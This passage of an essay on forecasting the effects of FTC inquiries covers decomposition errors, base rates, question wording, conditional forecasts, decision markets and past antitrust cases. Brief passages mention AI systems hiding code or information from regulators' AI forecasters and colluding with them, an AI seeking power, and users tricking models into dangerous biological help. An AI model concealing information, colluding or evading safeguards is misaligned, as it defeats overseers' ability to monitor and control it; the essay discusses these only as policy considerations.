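Yudkowsky also criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the odds that cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. In his reply, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk 2016), Kaufman said that he had used conditional probabilities throughout and knew of no other route to revival likely enough to change the result. He admitted that it is hard to fully imagine the earlier steps having succeeded, and that the "other" reasons for failure in his first version had added up to 75%. But he noted that Yudkowsky had offered only two examples. Businesses often predict how many website visitors will buy something by multiplying the rates at each step, and Kaufman thinks this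 works much better than guessing the overall rate.

Silver came to think that his forecast had been too low, though not absurdly so. *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016) quotes him as writing that 10% or 15% would have been appropriate, which is 5 to 7.5 times his original figure. Correcting an error of the same size in the worked example would raise the estimate for the litigation path from 1.5% to around 10%.

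Experiments give the method some support. MacGregor and Armstrong asked 280 people to estimate ten quantities, either directly or by multiplying parts. Splitting the problem improved five of the six estimates of very large numbers. People who estimated annual US car accidents directly were typically wrong by a factor of 93, while those who multiplied parts were typically wrong by a factor of less than two. Splitting made three of the four estimates of small numbers worse. For annual immigration from Argentina, the typical error grew from a factor of 5 to 47. MacGregor and Armstrong conclude that the method suits extreme and uncertain quantities, and that each part should be easier to estimate than the whole.

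The effect of an FTC study on AI risk is uncertain and probably extreme. Breaking the question into steps makes only some parts easier to estimate. Lawyers know a good deal about how long antitrust cases take, but whether competitors would cancel the effect of an order is almost as hard to estimate as the original question.

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent test, in which Gemini 3 Pro forecast 500 real events with and without forecasts of three to five related subquestions. The subquestions improved its Brier score (the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, where lower is better) from 0.141 to 0.132. Part of this modest gain may have come from doing the extra research two days later. The model also treated the subforecasts as evidence and did not have to multiply them, so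 the result supports splitting a question up to find relevant facts more than it supports the multiplication.

Lifland has his own doubts about chains of this kind. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had estimated the risk from power-seeking AI by multiplying the probabilities of a series of premises. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Lifland objected that this framing might systematically lead readers to estimates that were too low. He thought it emphasized avoiding a catastrophe, when people should ask whether humanity would reach a state in which one was extremely unlikely. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the AI researcher Nate Soares used the same steps and gave 77% where Carlsmith had given 5%. He thought even 77% was a bit low because he hadn't fully allowed for the fallacy, but he attributed most of the gap to real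 disagreement about AI.

A forecaster can check a chain for the fallacy by assuming the earlier steps have happened and estimating the remaining chance directly. If the FTC has won a binding order over one of the partnerships and very capable AI is still some way off, the figures in the worked example imply only a 20% chance that the order would matter (0.40 × 0.50). A forecaster who would say 50% on reading that news should use 50%, which raises the estimate for the litigation path from 1.5% to 3.75%.

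Another useful check is to divide a step further and see whether the answer changes. The 25% chance of a case could be split into three steps: the staff recommend suing, the commissioners agree, and no change of leadership stops them. To preserve the 25%, each step would need a probability of about 63%. Someone who gives each step 50% arrives at 12.5%, half the original estimate, without having any new information.

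Forecasters can check for omitted paths by asking people who disagree with the estimate how they think the effect would come about. The example leaves out the possibility that the study helps a foreign regulator, deters later investments, or makes companies more reluctant to share information about safety. But listing many paths can make an estimate too high, just as listing many steps can make it too low. Adding ten more paths with a 1% chance each would raise the total from 7.8% to about 17%, and few people can tell a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance.

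### Choosing comparable cases

Base rates depend on which past cases a forecaster counts as similar. A forecaster who expects nothing from the inquiry might compare it with all earlier 6(b) studies, which the FTC did not open to build a case, while one who expects a lot might choose famous antitrust cases, which are famous partly because they had consequences.

Even a sound base rate can mislead when it is applied to the wrong question. Bosse and colleagues noticed that when a large institution announces that it intends to do something, questions about whether it will do so within three months almost always resolve no. That is a good reason to doubt that an agency will meet a short deadline, but it gives little reason to think the agency will never act.

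The FTC's 2026 investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI, which looks for violations and covers security incidents, belongs in a different class from the 2024 study. Stanciuc (2026), in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*, reports that the agency also planned to send demands to outside AI organisations, and that Ferguson, its chair, has said companies should not release AI systems that are not safe. A forecaster might therefore raise the chance of a case to 40% and the chance that an order affects an important input to 60%. But less time remains before very capable AI may arrive, so the chance of an order in time might fall to 15%. The path then comes to

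0.40 × 0.15 × 0.60 × 0.50 = 1.8%,

hardly more than for the 2024 study. These figures are illustrative too, but they show how shorter timelines can cancel the advantage of a more relevant inquiry.

A forecaster can write down two or three reference classes before looking up how often each led to an order, then report the results for all of them. This guards against picking a class because it gives the answer the forecaster wants. If the results range from 1% to 10%, that range reflects the uncertainty better than any single figure within it.

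### Wording a question that two judges would resolve alike

Vague terms can make a forecast hard to resolve, even on subjects much simpler than AI risk. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about whether restaurants would regularly sell a dish made mainly from cultured meat for less than $100. Near the end of 2021, it was unclear what counted as a restaurant or as regular sales, and the parties needed an arbiter.

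Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*, which set the rules for a large forecasting website, recommend a test by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if a clairvoyant could definitively tell whether the event had happened. Lifland's question fails because someone who could see the future would still not know what would have happened without the inquiry, or how large an effect Lifland would consider "non-negligible".

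The question doesn't state a minimum delay, so two traders who expect the same events could give prices that differ by about a factor of two. With the delays assumed above, all three paths count if the minimum is one week, and the total is 7.8%. If the minimum is one month, voluntary change no longer counts, and the total falls to 4%.

| Wording of the market | Why judges might disagree | A possible replacement |
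|---|---|---|
| "if I believe" | It relies on one person, whose views may change | At least two of three named judges, who answer separately |
| "started a series of events" | Most events have several causes | A comparison with what would have happened if the FTC had never opened the study |
| "some change" | It could mean a law, a contract or a new habit | A binding order about the terms of one of the three partnerships |
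| "non-negligible impact" | It sets no minimum size and no direction | At least 30 days, with separate questions for earlier and later |
| No date in the rule | An effect might appear years later | An order in force by December 31, 2027 |

Metaculus suggests replacing a question that fails the test with several specific ones. For the FTC inquiry, the first could cover only what anyone can look up:

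*Between January 25, 2024 and December 31, 2027, will an order of the FTC or a US federal court take effect that requires Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google or Anthropic to change the investment, computing power or exclusivity terms of a partnership covered by the FTC's January 2024 study? Consent orders count once the FTC makes them final. An order that a court has suspended for the whole period does not count. FTC and court records decide the question.*

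A second would deal with the effect:

*If such an order takes effect, will at least two of three named judges, answering separately by June 30, 2028, estimate that it delayed the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher by at least 30 days, compared with a world in which the FTC had never opened the study? If a judge can't serve, a named substitute will. If no such order takes effect, the question is void.*

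The question would have to define "Superhuman AI Researcher". Two companion questions would be whether the order brought the arrival of such a researcher forward by at least 30 days, and whether it changed the probability of a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points in a stated direction.

Before publishing such questions, the author can ask two people to resolve them using a few invented endings. In one, Microsoft loosens its contract with OpenAI soon after the staff report, citing business reasons. In another, the FTC wins an order against Amazon and a court immediately suspends it until 2028, but Amazon changes its contract with Anthropic anyway. Reasonable judges could disagree about both endings under Lifland's rule, but the first question above resolves no in both cases because no order takes effect before 2028.

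Careful wording reduces disagreement about a question's outcome but does not eliminate it. Bosse and colleagues put their questions through strict checks for ambiguity, yet three AI agents failed to agree on the outcome of 131 out of 1,499. Two agents with identical instructions disagreed on 70. Metaculus, where people write the questions, has annulled about 8% of them. Questions about voluntary change would be particularly difficult because it is hard to confirm that something obscure did not happen. Companies can amend a contract without telling anyone, so a lack of news would be weak evidence that nothing had changed.

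The question about the effect is harder to resolve because nobody will observe the world without the study. One partial solution is reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for coming close to another group's estimates instead of to a known outcome. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes an experiment by Karger and colleagues with 1,284 people. Reciprocal scoring produced significantly more accurate answers than simply asking people what they thought, and was about as accurate as scoring them against the truth. Karger and colleagues also used the method to estimate how different policies would affect deaths from COVID-19, but nobody could check those answers. If both groups shared a mistaken belief, the forecasters would still score well, and three judges who shared one would resolve the question wrongly without dispute.

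Precise questions also leave out some of the ways the inquiry might matter. Lifland's wording covers all of them, including ones nobody has thought of, whereas a question about court orders covers only one. A forecaster who wants to estimate the total effect would need similar questions about voluntary changes and new laws, and one more in which the judges consider any other route. That last question would be nearly as vague as the original, but much less of the estimate would depend on it.

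## What conditional forecasts and prediction markets have estimated

Each step of a causal chain needs a conditional forecast, the probability of one event given that another happens. Since 2022, researchers have collected such forecasts about AI from experts and from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The forecasts cover laws, limits on computing power and governments' responses to disasters, but not inquiries like the FTC's.

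### Events that would change forecasters' minds

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. The institute wanted to know which events of the coming decades would reveal most about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

Interviewees first gave a probability that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. The interviewer then asked for events that were at least 10% likely to happen by about 2030 and would raise that probability a lot. Interviewees chose the best one, made it more specific, and gave a new probability of extinction assuming it had happened. They did the same for two later dates, often 2050 and 2070. The institute offered $1,000 for the most valuable questions and turned the suggestions into a set of 75.

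To rank the questions, the researchers measured how much each answer would change a forecaster's mind on average. If *U* is extinction and *c* is the event in question, the value of information is

P(*c*) × KL[P(*U* | *c*), P(*U*)] + P(not *c*) × KL[P(*U* | not *c*), P(*U*)],

where

KL[*p*, *q*] = *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a new probability *p* is from an old one *q*. Learning for certain whether extinction will happen would give the maximum possible value, −P(*U*) ln P(*U*) − (1 − P(*U*)) ln(1 − P(*U*)). Dividing the KL figure by this maximum gives a percentage that can be compared between forecasters.

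One superforecaster put the risk of extinction at 0.1%, and gave a 0.5% chance that by 2030 AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of their bank accounts, elections, travel or housing. The forecaster would raise the extinction estimate to 10% if that happened and lower it to about 0.05% if it didn't. The value of information is 0.00198, or 25% of the maximum possible 0.00791, which is extremely high.

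The measure is much less suited to ranking policies. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 5%, gives a new law a 30% chance of passing, and thinks the law would cut the risk to 4%. Cutting the risk by a fifth would be an enormous achievement, but the question of whether the law passes scores only 0.24%, because learning the answer would barely reduce the forecaster's uncertainty about extinction.

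Eight superforecasters rated 13 of the institute's questions, and seven of them also rated popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the institute's were on average nine times as informative about extinction as the popular ones (p = .025). Among questions that resolve later, the institute's were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10). The popular questions included whether AI could make a full-length film or beat a chess grandmaster, and knowing the answers to those would have barely changed the superforecasters' forecasts of extinction.

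The comparison somewhat favours the institute's questions, because the same superforecasters' quick ratings had helped decide which of the 75 went forward, whereas the researchers chose the others for their popularity. The ratings were also unstable. For the 2030 questions, the correlation between the one-minute ratings and the more careful ones two months later was only 0.03. The forecaster in the example above originally gave answers that put the same question at 1.8% instead of 25%.

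A few of the questions involve regulation or political attention. The figures below are average percentages of the maximum value of information.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI kills over a million people without anyone intending it, and the world's response barely reduces the chance of a repeat | 6.34% | Not asked |
| By 2050, developers try to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power, by choice or because a regulator makes them | 1.59% | 3.00% |
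| By 2070, experts think most economically useful AI would be dangerous, but Congress pays little attention | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| By 2050, the US legally limits how much computing power people or companies may have | 0.13% | Not asked |

The top question combines a disaster that kills a million people with a failed response. On average, the superforecasters thought extinction would be 23 times as likely if both happened, but they may have been reacting mostly to the deaths. Finding out how much the response matters would require a question about the same disaster followed by an effective response. One expert suggested an indicator about regulation itself, whether the world would fail to build up adequate rules for powerful AI by 2040, but the institute never turned it into a finished question.

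A companion study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), suggests that no single event is likely to settle the argument. The Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people worried about AI debate 11 sceptics for eight weeks. The worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' from 0.10% to 0.12%. Learning the answer to one of the best questions they found that would resolve by 2030 would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. Judges from the two groups would probably disagree about whether an FTC inquiry had changed catastrophic risk, even if the inquiry uncovered a great deal.

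### The 2023 policy workshop

In 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had just called for a six-month pause in developing the most advanced AI, ran a two-day workshop on policies to reduce AI risk. About 20 AI experts and professional forecasters took part, and five or six of them answered a typical question. Metaculus reported the median forecasts and concluded that meaningful US policy action before 2027 was unlikely. Enough time has passed to check some of the forecasts.

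| Event | Forecast in 2023 | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US requires reports on large training runs, by 2026 | 15% | President Biden required them in October 2023; President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
| US restricts computing capacity, by 2027 | 15% | Sanders and Casar's bill to pause advanced development had not become law |
| Three of the largest AI companies jointly commit to limit development or deployment, before 2027 | 50% | Arguably happened in May 2024 |
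| US and China sign a treaty on transparency about large training runs, by 2030 | 16% | Still open |

The general forecast looks broadly right, since the White House accord of October 2026, for example, was voluntary. But the participants counted a policy as meaningful only if it reduced existential risk by a non-trivial amount, so the forecast is about as hard to resolve as Lifland's market.

The government adopted the reporting rule within six months, although the participants had thought it unlikely to do so within three years. One surprise is weak evidence about a group's accuracy, since events with a 15% chance should happen about one time in seven. The rule lasted less than 15 months. If a forecast depends on a rule being in force when very capable AI arrives, the forecaster should therefore ask whether it will be in force then, as well as whether a government will adopt it.

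The joint commitment shows how much wording matters. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. Each company could set its own thresholds, so one judge might call this a commitment to limit development and another might not.

The participants also estimated what some policies would do. They worried that AI agents might repeatedly improve the software that turns a language model into an agent. They gave this a 90% chance if the US did not restrict how programs could call on AI models, and a 67% chance if it did. Adding a ban on openly releasing powerful models lowered the estimate to 60%. If the restriction itself causes the 23-point drop, a campaign that made the restriction ten percentage points more likely would reduce the chance of this self-improvement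 by 2.3 points. But the participants gave the restriction only a 7% chance of existing by 2027.

The forecasters expected limits on computing power to raise the chance of more than ten developers at the frontier in 2030 from 51% to 68%, partly because the leaders could no longer pull ahead by using more chips. More developers might intensify the race, but the group that discussed this thought the benefit of slower progress would probably outweigh that risk.

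Other forecasting projects have mostly estimated whether governments will act at all. Metaculus' *Regulation of AI* (2023) is a series of 70 questions about government regulation, focused on what the US could do soon. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* include whether the US would enact a law before 2026 that substantively regulated AI. These forecasts help estimate the probability of a law but don't estimate its effect.

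### Biological risk with and without safeguards

The most detailed estimates of what safeguards might achieve concern biological weapons. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They also asked how this risk would change if AI reached certain capabilities and if governments and companies took certain precautions.

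| Situation | Median expert's estimate of the risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The safeguards on AI would stop users from tricking models into giving dangerous help and keep companies from publishing model weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. The screening would require sellers of synthetic DNA and similar material to check their customers and orders. The experts estimated that the two measures together would remove about nine tenths of the risk that AI adds. This estimate is useful for judging regulation because the experts compared worlds with equally capable AI. In a simple comparison of futures with and without compulsory screening, AI capability would also differ.

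However, the experts were badly wrong about when AI would reach some of these capabilities. They thought the annual risk would rise to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that most participants did not expect this until after 2030, but that OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025. Because this condition had been met, the experts' own answers implied a much higher risk than their baseline. Their error about timing doesn't show that the 1.5% estimate is wrong.

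In principle, researchers can test whether people change their minds as they say they will. In August 2025, Active Site, a group running a randomised trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work, asked the Forecasting Research Institute to collect forecasts of the result. It also wanted participants to state in advance how each possible result would change their estimates of biological risk. The institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that estimates moved much closer together once participants had seen the trial's results and one another's forecasts. This agreement does not show that the estimates are accurate, and nobody can yet check the forecasts of the epidemic itself.

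### Why helpful rules can look harmful

Participants at the Metaculus workshop gave the US a 30% chance of restricting computing power by 2025 if a moderate AI catastrophe came first, compared with 10% otherwise. Strict rules, like FTC investigations, are therefore more likely in worlds where AI is already dangerous, so a forecast conditional on such rules reflects that danger as well as the rules' effect.

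Suppose there is a 30% chance of a serious incident, strict rules follow with the probabilities above, and those rules always reduce the risk of a later catastrophe by a quarter. The 30% chance and the one-quarter reduction are invented.

| | Chance of strict rules | Risk with strict rules | Risk without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a serious incident | 30% | 15% | 20% |
| No serious incident | 10% | 3% | 4% |
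| Conditional forecast | | 9.75% | 8% |
| Causal estimate | | 6.6% | 8.8% |

The conditional forecasts make strict rules look harmful, although they help in every case. Incidents have occurred in 56% of the worlds with strict rules but in only 25% of the worlds without them. The risk given strict rules is therefore

(0.30 × 0.30 × 15% + 0.70 × 0.10 × 3%) / 0.16 = 9.75%,

where 0.16 is the overall chance of strict rules. To estimate the effect of the rules, a forecaster should keep the chance of an incident at 30% in both cases. With strict rules everywhere, the risk is 0.30 × 15% + 0.70 × 3% = 6.6%. With none, it is 8.8%.

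Statisticians call this confounding, which means that a third factor, here the incident, affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. It can also make a policy look better than it is. If competent governments are more likely both to pass strict rules and to handle emergencies well, some of the effect of their competence will look like an effect of the rules.

The conditional trees have the same limitation. McCaslin and her colleagues did not require the links to be causal or ask the interviewees whether they were. The experts thought that if AI shut many people out of important services, extinction was more than twice as likely as if it didn't. This surprised Will Aldred, who wrote the report on the Metaculus workshop. He accepted that such an event would be evidence of more dangerous AI, but said it might also frighten governments into action. The Forecasting Research Institute replied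 that only four to six experts had answered each question. It added that in the companion study, the worried group thought a series of escalating disasters would lower the eventual risk, mostly because of the reaction Aldred had described.

One remedy is to ask about combinations of events. The institute asked superforecasters about all 16 combinations of four events, and seven superforecasters answered. They thought extinction would be 10.7 times as likely as their current estimate if all four events happened and 0.3 times as likely if none did. If one of the four had been the passage of a strict law, researchers could have compared forecasts with and without it while holding the other three events fixed. They would still have missed any common cause that was not on the list.

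### Decision markets

In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2013), the economist Robin Hanson proposed using conditional forecasts to choose policies. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and betting markets would determine which policies increase it. For each proposal, traders in one market would bet on future welfare if the government adopts it, and traders in another would bet on future welfare if it doesn't. The organisers would refund all bets in the market whose condition fails. If the price in the first market were clearly higher, the government would adopt the proposal.

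With the numbers in the table above, well-informed traders would price the risk of catastrophe at 9.75% with strict rules and 8% without them, so the government would reject rules that reduce the risk. The traders would not be making a mistake, because they win or lose money only if the condition comes true and so have a reason to consider what else would probably be true in that case.

This problem disappears if traders already know everything that affects the decision. Once they know whether an incident has occurred, they compare two numbers in the same row of the table, and the difference shows the actual effect of strict rules. Officials could therefore publish their evidence and keep the market open until just before they decide. This would be difficult for FTC investigations because the agency normally keeps them secret, and its announcement of a lawsuit often reveals something about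 what it has found.

A second fix is to make some decisions at random. Suppose a lottery settles one decision in 20, and the organisers refund all bets on the other 19. Among the decisions settled by lottery, strict rules would be equally likely with or without an incident, so the prices should approach 6.6% and 8.8%. But traders would keep winnings from only one bet in 20, so stakes would have to be 20 times as large to give the same reward for research.

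The law also limits which regulatory actions could be randomised. The FTC could not sue a company at random, but it could randomise the date of a study under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which requires no suspicion of wrongdoing. Randomising which company it studies would be less informative about AI timelines, because an inquiry into one developer may also change what its competitors do.

### Reading an effect from a change in price

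Forecasters can also look at how prices in an ordinary prediction market change after news. In April 2026, Florida opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI while people were betting on when the company would release GPT-5.5. If the investigation was likely to delay the release, the price of a bet on an early release should have fallen as soon as traders heard the news.

Markets with several deadlines allow such a fall to be converted into days. The prices below are invented to show the calculation, which assumes the news arrived on 20 April.

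| GPT-5.5 released by | Price before the news | Price after the news |
|---|---|---|
| 30 April | 70% | 66% |
| 31 May | 90% | 88% |
| 30 June | 97% | 96% |

The expected delay is the area between the two sets of prices over time. If the gap grows steadily from zero on 20 April and changes steadily between deadlines, it averages 2 percentage points for 10 days, then 3 points for 31 days and 1.5 points for 30 days:

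0.02 × 10 + 0.03 × 31 + 0.015 × 30 ≈ 1.6 days.

This estimate leaves out any delay beyond June and assumes that nothing else moved the prices. The chance of a release by a fixed date falls a little each day without one, so a forecaster has to compare prices shortly before and after the news or subtract the usual decline. If a rumour about the model appeared on the same afternoon, the two effects would be almost impossible to separate. If traders had expected the investigation, the price would have fallen before Florida announced it.

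A market on a competitor's next model can serve as a rough control. If its price and the price for the investigated company's model both fall by four points, the cause is probably something that affects the whole industry. That could still be the investigation, if traders think other companies will be investigated next.

Even a perfect estimate would cover only the release of one product. OpenAI could use a finished model internally while its lawyers dealt with Florida, so its research might not slow down at all.

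Prices in thin markets, which have few traders and little money at stake, are too noisy for this method. With about 15 traders, as on Lifland's market, one person's change of mind can easily move the price by several points. In the example above, a random four-point move would look like a delay of a day and a half. An unchanged price is no better evidence, since traders may simply not have looked at the market since the news came out.

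Prices may also stay wrong for years when a market resolves far in the future, because traders earn little by correcting them. Suppose a share pays $1 if no AI catastrophe happens by the end of 2035, and costs 95 cents although the true chance of avoiding one is 99%. A buyer can expect to earn less than half a percent a year, which is worse than a savings account. Bets on extinction have a further problem, because nobody who bet on it could collect the winnings. If an inquiry changed catastrophic risk by 0.1 percentage points, the change would not be visible in the price of a market like this, even if every trader had noticed it.

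### Forecasts that trigger regulation

Jason Abaluck, an economist at Yale, wants regulators to act directly on forecasts. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026), he argues that under existing proposals, regulators would often wait until a model has shown a dangerous capability, which may be too late. He proposes that a government agency or its contractor instead run a set of AI forecasters with read-only access to every frontier company's code, training runs and research notes.

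Each forecaster would estimate the probability of specific disasters over the next one, three, six and twelve months if the company continued its current and planned research. A high enough estimate would trigger regulatory action, most naturally a pause in frontier development. The company could resume once the forecast risk of doing so had stayed low for a fixed period.

Abaluck wants these forecasts to be as precise as the contracts on a commercial betting site. In his example, the condition is that OpenAI gives the public general access to a future GPT-7 before June 2028 without stronger biological safeguards. Forecasters would estimate the chance that an incident in which the model played a substantial part kills at least a million people by June 2029.

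Abaluck found that the best AI models were about as accurate as the median member of the public but less accurate than superforecasters. Before relying on the models, he would test them on more frequent events, such as model release dates, benchmark results and minor security incidents, and he would use superforecasters alongside them until the models were as accurate. Good results on such events would be encouraging, but they would provide little evidence about whether a forecast of a 1% chance of a million deaths should be 0.1%.

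Companies would have a strong reason to hide information, and their AI systems might too. Abaluck proposes audits and heavy penalties for concealment. He would also use forecasters built on several different models, without telling the companies which, to make it harder for AI systems to collude. He admits that it is probably impossible to completely stop models from hiding code.

Regulators' decisions could also confound conditional forecasts. If regulators stop the projects that look dangerous, the projects that continue will mostly be ones they considered safe. A forecaster who conditions on research continuing would then report a low risk, even though the risk of letting every project continue might be high. To avoid this, the question would have to specify that research continues regardless of what the regulator has learned.

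Abaluck recognises that regulators would ideally have forecasts of how each possible intervention would change the risk, but he starts with the simpler kind because an intervention's effect depends heavily on its details. A regulator could therefore infer from a high forecast that something needed to change, but not whether a pause, tighter security or some other order would help most. Abaluck also leaves mostly open how high the risk must be to justify action. He thinks a risk of extinction above 10% within a year would demand immediate action, but that even a modest risk could justify a shutdown.

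## What past inquiries led to and how long they took

None of these forecasting projects has included a question about inquiries like the FTC's, so earlier inquiries are the best guide to the early steps of the causal chain. The table lists the main inquiries since 2023 into frontier AI companies and their largest suppliers and investors. It also includes two older lawsuits against big technology companies, for which the months run from the day the government sued.

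| Inquiry or lawsuit | Opened | Outcome by December 2026 | Months | Change at the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC consumer-protection investigation of OpenAI | July 2023 | No public result | 41 so far | None known |
| UK review of Microsoft and OpenAI | December 2023 | Closed in March 2025 | 15 | Microsoft loosened its ties to OpenAI, for disputed reasons |
| FTC study of AI partnerships | January 2024 | Staff report in January 2025 | 12 | As above |
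| UK review of Amazon and Anthropic | April 2024 | Closed in September 2024 | 5 | None known |
| Justice Department antitrust investigation of Nvidia | June 2024 | No known case | 30 so far | None known |
| FTC antitrust investigation of Microsoft and OpenAI | June 2024 | No known case | 30 so far | As for the UK review |
| UK review of Alphabet and Anthropic | July 2024 | Closed in November 2024 | 4 | None known |
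| Justice Department lawsuit over Google search | October 2020 | Remedies in September 2025 | 59 | Google must drop exclusive contracts and share some search data |
| FTC lawsuit against Meta | December 2020 | Meta won in November 2025 | 59 | None ordered |

### How the AI inquiries ended

The FTC's study of partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers took a year. The cloud companies had invested in return for rights to a share of the developers' revenue and, in some cases, a say in their decisions. In their report of 17 January 2025, the FTC staff wrote that the partnerships could make it harder for other developers to get computing power and engineers, and that the cloud companies might see sensitive technical and business information that nobody else could. The staff did not conclude that anyone had broken the law.

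Three days later Andrew Ferguson, who had partly dissented from the report, replaced Lina Khan as chair. No case over the partnerships is known to have followed, and Ferguson seems to see little need for one. In August 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast (2026), he said competition among language model developers already looked healthy because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta were releasing models almost weekly. He saw bigger risks to competition in the chips, power and construction that AI needs, so the FTC may be more likely to sue a supplier than a developer.

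In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) closed all three of its reviews without deciding whether the deals harmed competition, because they did not count as mergers it could investigate. Amazon's deal with Anthropic did not qualify because Anthropic's UK turnover was too low. The CMA found that Google had not gained "material influence" (the weakest form of control that UK merger law covers) over Anthropic. Microsoft had held that kind of influence over OpenAI since 2019, but the CMA did not think Microsoft had since gained actual control.

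The other inquiries have no publicly known outcome. The FTC's 2023 investigation covered false statements that ChatGPT made about real people and a bug that exposed some users' payment details. In June 2024 the two US antitrust agencies split responsibility for inquiries into AI companies, with the Justice Department taking Nvidia and the FTC taking Microsoft and OpenAI. An agency can drop an investigation without telling the public, so some of these may have ended long ago.

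### Two lawsuits that took five years

The Justice Department sued Google in October 2020 for protecting its monopoly in search with exclusive contracts. Judge Amit Mehta ruled against the company in August 2024 and took another 13 months to decide on remedies. He banned exclusive contracts, including ones for Google's Gemini app, but did not make Google sell its Chrome browser. Google appealed in January 2026.

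In November 2024 the Justice Department asked the judge in this case to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including about 14% of Anthropic, a frontier developer. Anthropic told the court that a forced sale would lower its value, make it harder to raise money, and help larger competitors. The department dropped the demand in March 2025, saying a sale might have unintended consequences for AI.

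The threat therefore lasted less than four months, and it does not seem to have cut off Anthropic's funding. In January 2025 Google reportedly agreed to invest another $1 billion. Days before the department backed down, Anthropic raised $3.5 billion at a valuation of $61.5 billion. Investors might have paid more without the threat, but Anthropic can't have been short of willing investors. Even a forced sale would have left Anthropic with the money Google had already invested, because the buyer would have paid Google for the shares. Anthropic would mainly have lost Google's future investment.

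The FTC's case against Meta failed partly because it took so long. The agency sued in December 2020, arguing that Facebook had bought Instagram and WhatsApp to protect a monopoly in social networking. Judge James Boasberg ruled in November 2025 that the FTC had to prove Meta had a monopoly at the time of the ruling, whether or not it had one in the past. By then TikTok had become one of Meta's strongest competitors. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

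An AI case would be especially vulnerable to this problem. If frontier developers overtake one another every few weeks, a company that looks dominant when the government sues could easily be in third place by the trial. A supplier of chips or data centres would probably keep its position for longer, so a case against one would be less likely to become outdated.

### Base rates from a small sample

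None of the seven AI inquiries in the table is known to have led to a case or a binding order. It would be wrong to conclude that the chance is zero. A common correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. With *s* successes in *n* attempts, the estimate is

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2) = (0 + 1) / (7 + 2) ≈ 11%.

This figure happens to equal the price on Lifland's market, but it is only the chance that an inquiry leads to a case or an order, whether or not either affects timelines or risk.

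The uncertainty is large. If the true chance were 35%, all seven inquiries would still come to nothing about 5% of the time, since 0.65^7 ≈ 0.05. Three of the seven may be unfinished. Counting only the other four gives an estimate of 17% and makes it hard to rule out a true chance as high as 53%.

The inquiries were not independent either. One authority carried out all three UK reviews under the same law, and three of the seven inquiries concerned Microsoft's ties to OpenAI. Counting the UK reviews as one inquiry would raise the estimate from 11% to 14%.

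The selection of inquiries in the table biases the share that led to cases in both directions. Investigations that end quietly are the least likely to become known, so the true share is lower than it looks. Leaving out small companies has the opposite effect, because the FTC has won orders against them much more easily. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, recalls the agency's 2024 settlement with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. The FTC announced the settlement in September and made the order final in December. A year later, with Ferguson as chair, it cancelled the order.

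The table includes Google and Meta because the government sued them, so they provide no evidence about how often inquiries lead to lawsuits. They provide a little evidence about what happens after the government sues. It won remedies in one of the two cases, and each case lasted at least four years and eleven months.

These figures can replace some of the guesses in the worked example, which gave the litigation path a 25% chance of a case and a 30% chance of an order in time. Suppose a forecaster lowers the first to 11% and, because court cases take so long, the second to 10%. The litigation path becomes

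0.11 × 0.10 × 0.40 × 0.50 ≈ 0.2%,

down from 1.5%. The total for all three paths falls only from 7.8% to 6.6%, because most of it came from voluntary changes and new laws. A forecaster who learns that antitrust cases are slow and rare should therefore give up on the courts but not necessarily on the inquiry.

### How far AI advances during a case

METR found that AI time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, they would double about 8.4 times (59 / 7) in the 59 months of the Google case. At the recent rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, they would double more than 16 times.

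| Length of inquiry | Example | Growth in time horizon, doubling every 7 months | Growth, doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | UK review of Alphabet and Anthropic | 1.5 times | 2.2 times |
| 12 months | FTC study of AI partnerships | 3.3 times | 10 times |
| 15 months | UK review of Microsoft and OpenAI | 4.4 times | 18 times |
| 59 months | Google search case | About 345 times | About 86,000 times |

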